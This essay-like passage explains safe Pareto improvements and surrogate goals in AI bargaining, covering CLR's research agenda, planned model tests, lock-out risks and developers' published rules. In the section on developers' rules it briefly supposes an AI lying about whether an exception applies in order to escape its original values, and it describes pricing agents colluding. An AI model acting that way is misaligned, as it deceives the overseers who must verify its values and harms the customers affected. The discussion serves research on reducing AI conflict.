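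Agents could also make it easier to share secrets. A union's agent might read a firm's accounts on a sealed machine, report only whether the firm can afford a 5% raise, and then delete everything it has read, which a human accountant cannot do. However, the firm decides what goes into the accounts, and some relevant facts, such as how long its owners would tolerate a strike, may not be recorded anywhere.

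DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining leaves out private information. DiGiovanni expects that adding it would not greatly change the case for the most promising ways to reduce conflict, such as SPIs. Baumann's work on private information gives some reason to doubt this, because a target that doesn't know how much a threat would harm the threatener can lose bargaining power by adopting a surrogate goal.

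### The principal's hidden influence

A firm that uses AI agents can run a thousand mock negotiations overnight and keep the version of the agent that earns the most, whereas a client who hires a lawyer has to guess how aggressive the lawyer is.

That version may well be aggressive. In *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared people, several language models and custom Bayesian agents, which calculate with probabilities, in the same bargaining games. The Bayesian agents earned the most, even though other players often rejected their aggressive proposals.

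Aggression pays less when a rejected demand leads to a damaging conflict, and an SPI can take that damage away. Suppose a firm tests two agents and finds the following:

| | Cautious agent | Aggressive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deal | 95% | 70% |
| Value of a deal to the firm | 50 | 70 |
| Average result if a clash costs the firm 20 | 46.5 | 43 |
| Average result if an SPI makes a clash free | 47.5 | 49 |

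The firm does better with the cautious agent when clashes are harmful, but with the aggressive one once the safe Pareto improvement (SPI) makes them harmless. It doesn't have to tell either agent about SPIs, so the chosen agent's instructions would not reveal why the firm chose it.

### Leaders and developers

An AI agent doesn't bill by the hour or stand for election, so it doesn't have those reasons to prolong a dispute. This helps where a lawyer or union official would otherwise do so, but not where a head of state who gains from a war writes the agent's instructions.

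A developer decides how its model tends to bargain but doesn't bear the loss when a customer's negotiation fails, and it may attract customers by offering an agent that concedes less. A developer whose model often serves both sides has more reason to prevent such failures, since each one harms two of its customers.

### How early choices could rule SPIs out

If AIs can make better commitments than people, and an SPI benefits everyone who adopts it, advanced AIs might adopt SPIs without help. DiGiovanni thinks they probably will. But in the research agenda that the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) published in April 2026, DiGiovanni gives two reasons why this is not overwhelmingly likely. First, AIs may become more capable in general without reasoning carefully about unfamiliar ways to bargain. Second, by the time an AI sees the value of an SPI, the AI itself, an earlier AI or a person may have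 made a choice that rules it out, which DiGiovanni calls lock-out.

Even without lock-out, a conflict could break out before anyone puts an SPI in place. CLR emphasizes this danger less because asking developers to keep an option open is less controversial than asking them to use it.

**Implementation lock-out** happens when an AI can no longer carry out an SPI. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval, so that it doesn't drift from the values they gave it. The AI could ask for approval to adopt a surrogate goal, but not if a war between AIs had wiped out humanity. The surviving AI may then face further threats from other AIs, and a surrogate goal might still prevent terrible outcomes. DiGiovanni suggests adding an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot check with humans.

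The same rule could cause trouble in a much less extreme case, since two agents may finish a negotiation in seconds while the people who could approve a surrogate goal are asleep. DiGiovanni's exception would not clearly cover this, because the AI could reach its overseers by waiting. Developers could avoid the problem by approving a particular surrogate goal in advance.

Adopting a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) may not require developers to change the agent's values. A concession-equivalent policy doesn't require a new goal, and the scaffold that Oesterheld and colleagues tested came close to being such a policy. A rule against changing an agent's values might therefore block fewer SPIs than DiGiovanni's example suggests.

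**Incentive lock-out** happens when an AI can still carry out an SPI but its counterparts no longer have a reason to accept it. Suppose a developer releases an agent that always demands 60% of a disputed resource, and a year later adds a clause that replaces any fight with a coin toss. A counterpart may suspect that the developer chose 60% because it already planned to add the clause. If the developer kept no record of its reasons, it can't easily prove otherwise, and the counterpart may refuse the coin toss.

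Timing could also matter because, as DiGiovanni notes, it may be harder to give parties a reason to use SPIs when one of them commits first. A developer that waits too long could become the second to commit and lose the chance to use them. Surrogate goals may also need to be in place before any other bargaining commitment.

A developer should put off rigid commitments until it understands them, to avoid implementation lock-out, but it may have to make some commitments early to avoid incentive lock-out. DiGiovanni's idea of committing in stages is a possible compromise, because an agent could adopt a surrogate goal now and leave its demands undecided.

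An agent that needs more time could also refuse to look at its counterpart's commitments for a while. In DiGiovanni's model, Bob may commit early to a high demand because he expects Alice to see it and give way. He has less reason to do this if he knows she won't look until she has made her own commitment. But Bob can also refuse to look, and the two may then commit to incompatible demands.

### CLR's tests and its pitch to developers

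CLR wants to find out whether current language models already favour choices that would rule SPIs out. DiGiovanni plans to look for several kinds of failure:

- A model makes or recommends a commitment that is incompatible with an SPI, including one that the user asked for.
- A model doesn't suggest an SPI in a situation where one would clearly help.
- A model reads an accurate definition of an SPI and still can't tell whether an example fits it.
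- A model rejects an SPI because it makes an obvious mistake about the other side's incentives, or because it treats a contested theory as settled.
- A model commits itself in a high-stakes decision without looking for relevant information, although it has the time and the tools.

For example, a user might ask for a contract that binds a company to sue a supplier unless the supplier pays in full by Friday. An assistant that only drafted the contract would fail the test. A good assistant could also point out that the supplier may have bound itself not to pay, and suggest a procedure for that case that is cheaper than suing.

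CLR's first tests are conversations. It then plans to test agents that negotiate through subagents, and finally agents in simulated worlds such as Welfare Diplomacy, a version of the board game Diplomacy in which countries can invest in their people's welfare as well as in armies. It also wants to check whether a simple remedy, such as giving the model reading material about SPIs, improves its choices.

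Marking the models' answers will be difficult because a model that declines an SPI, expecting the other side to bargain harder, may be right, and researchers disagree about when that happens. DiGiovanni therefore wants to count only unambiguous mistakes. These may occur in only a small share of high-stakes negotiations, and DiGiovanni says it is unclear how much the behaviour of today's models reveals about future ones.

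CLR also plans to collect scenarios in which lock-out could happen and turn them into a checklist for people and AIs. One item on it might be whether a commitment would still bind an agent after its counterpart had made an incompatible one. CLR may abandon this plan if most of the danger comes from commitment races, which a checklist can't easily prevent, or from mistakes that people and AIs would avoid just by knowing about SPIs.

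The findings would support a written pitch to the technical staff who decide how AI companies train and deploy their models. DiGiovanni wants the pitch to include real examples of harmful reasoning by leading models and propose inexpensive ways to prevent it without far-reaching changes to training.

### Progress by summer 2026

In February 2026, before it published the agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) held a workshop on what AI companies could do to make SPIs more likely. According to CLR's *Summer Update 2026*, outside participants stressed that the basic concepts needed more work and that researchers should test models for unambiguously bad behaviour. Both became central parts of the agenda.

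By the summer, CLR had posted a brief report on its first tests of whether models were willing to make commitments that unwisely lock out SPIs. The update doesn't give a failure rate for any model. A related guide, *Evals for SPI-incompatible behavior and reasoning*, covers how to run such tests, what to try next and which behaviour counts as unambiguously bad. CLR did not list the pitch to companies among its progress.

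CLR was also building a benchmark to measure how well models understand and reason about SPIs. It hopes to delegate some of its research to AI assistants and needs to know which tasks it can trust them with. DiGiovanni's informal impression in spring 2026 was that models helped with some tasks but were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with plenty of background material. Newer models may do better. CLR plans to keep the benchmark private for now, because companies could use it to train models in general conceptual reasoning, which might also have harmful uses.

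Very few people work on this. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Announcing the Safe Pareto Improvements (SPI) Fundamentals* puts the total at about 2.5 full-time workers and advertises a four-week online course, held in August 2026, to train more. One of the eight fellows in CLR's 2026 summer research programme was working on SPIs.

### Will capable AIs solve the problem themselves?

Some readers doubted that the agenda was a good use of time. One asked why powerful AIs would not discover these methods themselves, and what tests on current models could reveal about more powerful ones. DiGiovanni replied that AI safety researchers often study current systems to prepare for more dangerous ones, and pointed to the risk of lock-out.

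The reply is weaker when the lock-out comes from an irrevocable commitment. A more capable AI may see at once that its predecessor reasoned badly about SPIs and correct the mistake, but it can't undo such a commitment. Nobody has yet documented an AI system that made one in a serious dispute, so it is hard to say how likely such commitments are. Kovařík asked CLR to add a list of concrete situations in which SPIs should help, and DiGiovanni agreed that concrete scenarios are important.

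Another reader expected smart agents to avoid the problem by using a better decision theory (a general rule for choosing actions). Such agents could refuse unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If Alice accepts a demand for 60 only 80% of the time, Bob can expect 48 from making it, so he does better by asking for 50.

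DiGiovanni answered that Bob may have committed before he learned that Alice would use this policy. Bob would then keep demanding 60, and they would clash one time in five. The two sides may also disagree about which split is fair. An SPI could make those clashes less damaging, so it would be useful even to agents that follow the policy.

Oesterheld has some sympathy for a broader version of this objection. If researchers solve the basic problems of decision theory and game theory, AIs will use SPIs or something better, however little people understand them. If researchers fail, adding SPIs by hand won't help. He still thinks SPIs are worth analysing, because they may depend on details of an agent's design that developers would otherwise overlook.

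The two lines of research also overlap. DiGiovanni asks how an AI's attitude to decision theory affects its willingness to use SPIs, and notes that an AI may not correct a bad attitude on its own. If it doesn't, early systems could influence their successors' bargaining even without a binding commitment.

### When good intentions backfire

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) warns that training a model to avoid lock-out could inadvertently make it delay commitments that would support SPIs. A renegotiation clause and a contract to honour the result of a simulated war are both binding commitments, so a model that has learned to avoid anything irreversible might reject them. CLR therefore concentrates on specific mistakes and doesn't try to change how models bargain in general.

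SPIs can also help people who should not be helped, such as extortionists. Extortion becomes more attractive if the threat is cheaper, legal or easier on the conscience. In the earlier example of Bob and Alice, a surrogate goal reduced Bob's expected loss from each threat from $580 to $180. But some rivals who would never run hostile advertisements might be willing to threaten to burn their own money. If the surrogate goal attracted four times as many threats, Bob would lose $720 for every $580 he would have lost without it.

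Some threats are useful to society. Kovařík mentions taxes and the police, and asks whether SPIs could deal with harmful threats without disrupting the useful ones. If a factory owner knows that an SPI will make any conflict with the environmental regulator less damaging, they might choose an agent that resists more, and the threat of a fine would then prevent less pollution.

Collusion is a more immediate concern, because firms already let software set prices. Two airlines could give their pricing agents a clause that ends any price war by returning both to an agreed higher fare, at their passengers' expense. Cartels often collapse because members secretly cut their prices, and agents that can read each other's code could prevent that. Using software gives the firms no legal protection. In 2015, David Topkins, who sold posters online, agreed to plead guilty in the United States to using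 pricing algorithms to fix prices with other sellers.

A developer can't tell from the two bargaining parties' payoffs whether an agreement harms somebody else, so it would need rules that depend on the subject of the dispute. For example, an agent might be allowed to replace a trial with arbitration but not to fix prices with a competitor.

### Developers' rules and pledges

DiGiovanni believes that an exception for surrogate goals would add very little risk of an AI acquiring bad values. But the AI would have to decide whether its new goal was a genuine surrogate and whether it was unable to reach a human. An AI that wanted to escape its original values could misjudge or lie about both when nobody could check. An enemy might also cut the AI's communications to trigger the exception. A rule without exceptions is easier to train and test, which is a reason to approve specific surrogate goals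 beforehand instead.

Developers' published rules for their models touch on this question in general terms. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks them not to influence the values of any AI, including themselves, in ways that their principals have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. An AI that can't ask could still consider what the answer would have been, so this isn't a strict requirement for approval. OpenAI's Model Spec, as of the end of 2025, barred models from pursuing goals beyond those that follow from their instructions and the Spec itself. Under that rule, a model could not adopt a surrogate goal on its own initiative, but a user could presumably assign it one.

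Both documents also call for care before actions that are hard to undo. Such care might stop an agent from issuing a hasty ultimatum, but it could equally delay a renegotiation clause. CLR's summer update mentions no developer that has adopted an SPI or changed its rules to allow one.

A published rule also binds a developer only as long as the developer keeps it. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped this pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

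In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, September 2026). Each company can now cite the other's promise, but the two pledges are not an enforceable contract.

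Anthropic's pause pledge could have put it at a disadvantage if competitors did not pause too. A well-designed safe Pareto improvement (SPI) avoids this problem because it takes effect only if the other side takes part. But Anthropic could also change its pledge without anyone else's agreement, and an SPI can have the same weakness. A developer about to lose a simulated conflict has a strong reason to retrain or withdraw its agent, so a policy on the developer's website would not reassure a careful counterpart.

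### What developers could do

Developers can influence many negotiations at once, since thousands of principals may use the same model. Their mistakes spread equally widely.

| Step | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Add clear material about SPIs to the training data | Low, if good material exists | Models propose SPIs where an ordinary deal would do, or repeat the terms without understanding them |
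| Require a review before irreversible commitments | Slower negotiations and some lost deals | The review also blocks or delays commitments that SPIs need |
| Approve specific surrogate goals in advance | Safety and legal review for each goal | The goal attracts new threats, or the approval is too broad |
| Test models for choices that rule out SPIs | Time from the few people who know the subject | Tests miss rare failures or count a justified refusal as a mistake |

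Tests are a sensible first step because they don't change how a model bargains. Adding training material also takes little effort, but developers should compare the model's behaviour before and after. For example, they could check whether the model signs ordinary contracts as readily as before, and whether it has started to demand more when it expects an SPI to make conflict less harmful.

A review of irreversible commitments can be narrower than a ban on them. Before committing, the agent could ask what happens if its counterpart has already made an incompatible commitment, whether it can add a fallback for that case, and whether waiting an hour would do any harm. An agent needs this review before it binds a company to years of litigation, but not before it buys a train ticket.

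### What principals could do

A principal controls fewer negotiations but knows more about them, including which conflicts would be most damaging and what a counterpart would find believable.

| Step | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct the agent to treat surrogate threats like real ones | A prompt or scaffold, plus testing | The agent responds unequally, so threats don't move or the threatener gains leverage |
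| Sign a contract that replaces a clash with something milder | Legal fees, deposits and talks over which SPI to use | The other side bargains harder, or a court refuses to enforce the contract |
| Adopt the surrogate goal before setting any demands, and keep records | Less freedom to adjust the agent later | Circumstances change, or the counterpart doubts the records |

Suppose Bob protects his business this way. He first picks an agent he would be content to use if every threat were real, and deposits a dated copy with a third party. He then adds the instruction about burned money and has an auditor check that the agent gives in equally often to both kinds of threat. He lets the agent decide how firmly to resist Alice only after this check. If he later replaces the agent with a tougher model, the deposited copy will show that he did.

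Bob can do all of this without Alice's consent, but a token-game contract of the kind Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe needs both of them to sign. The easiest time to propose one is probably during the routine renewal of a supply contract or licence, when the parties are not in a dispute and neither knows who will have the stronger position in the next dispute.
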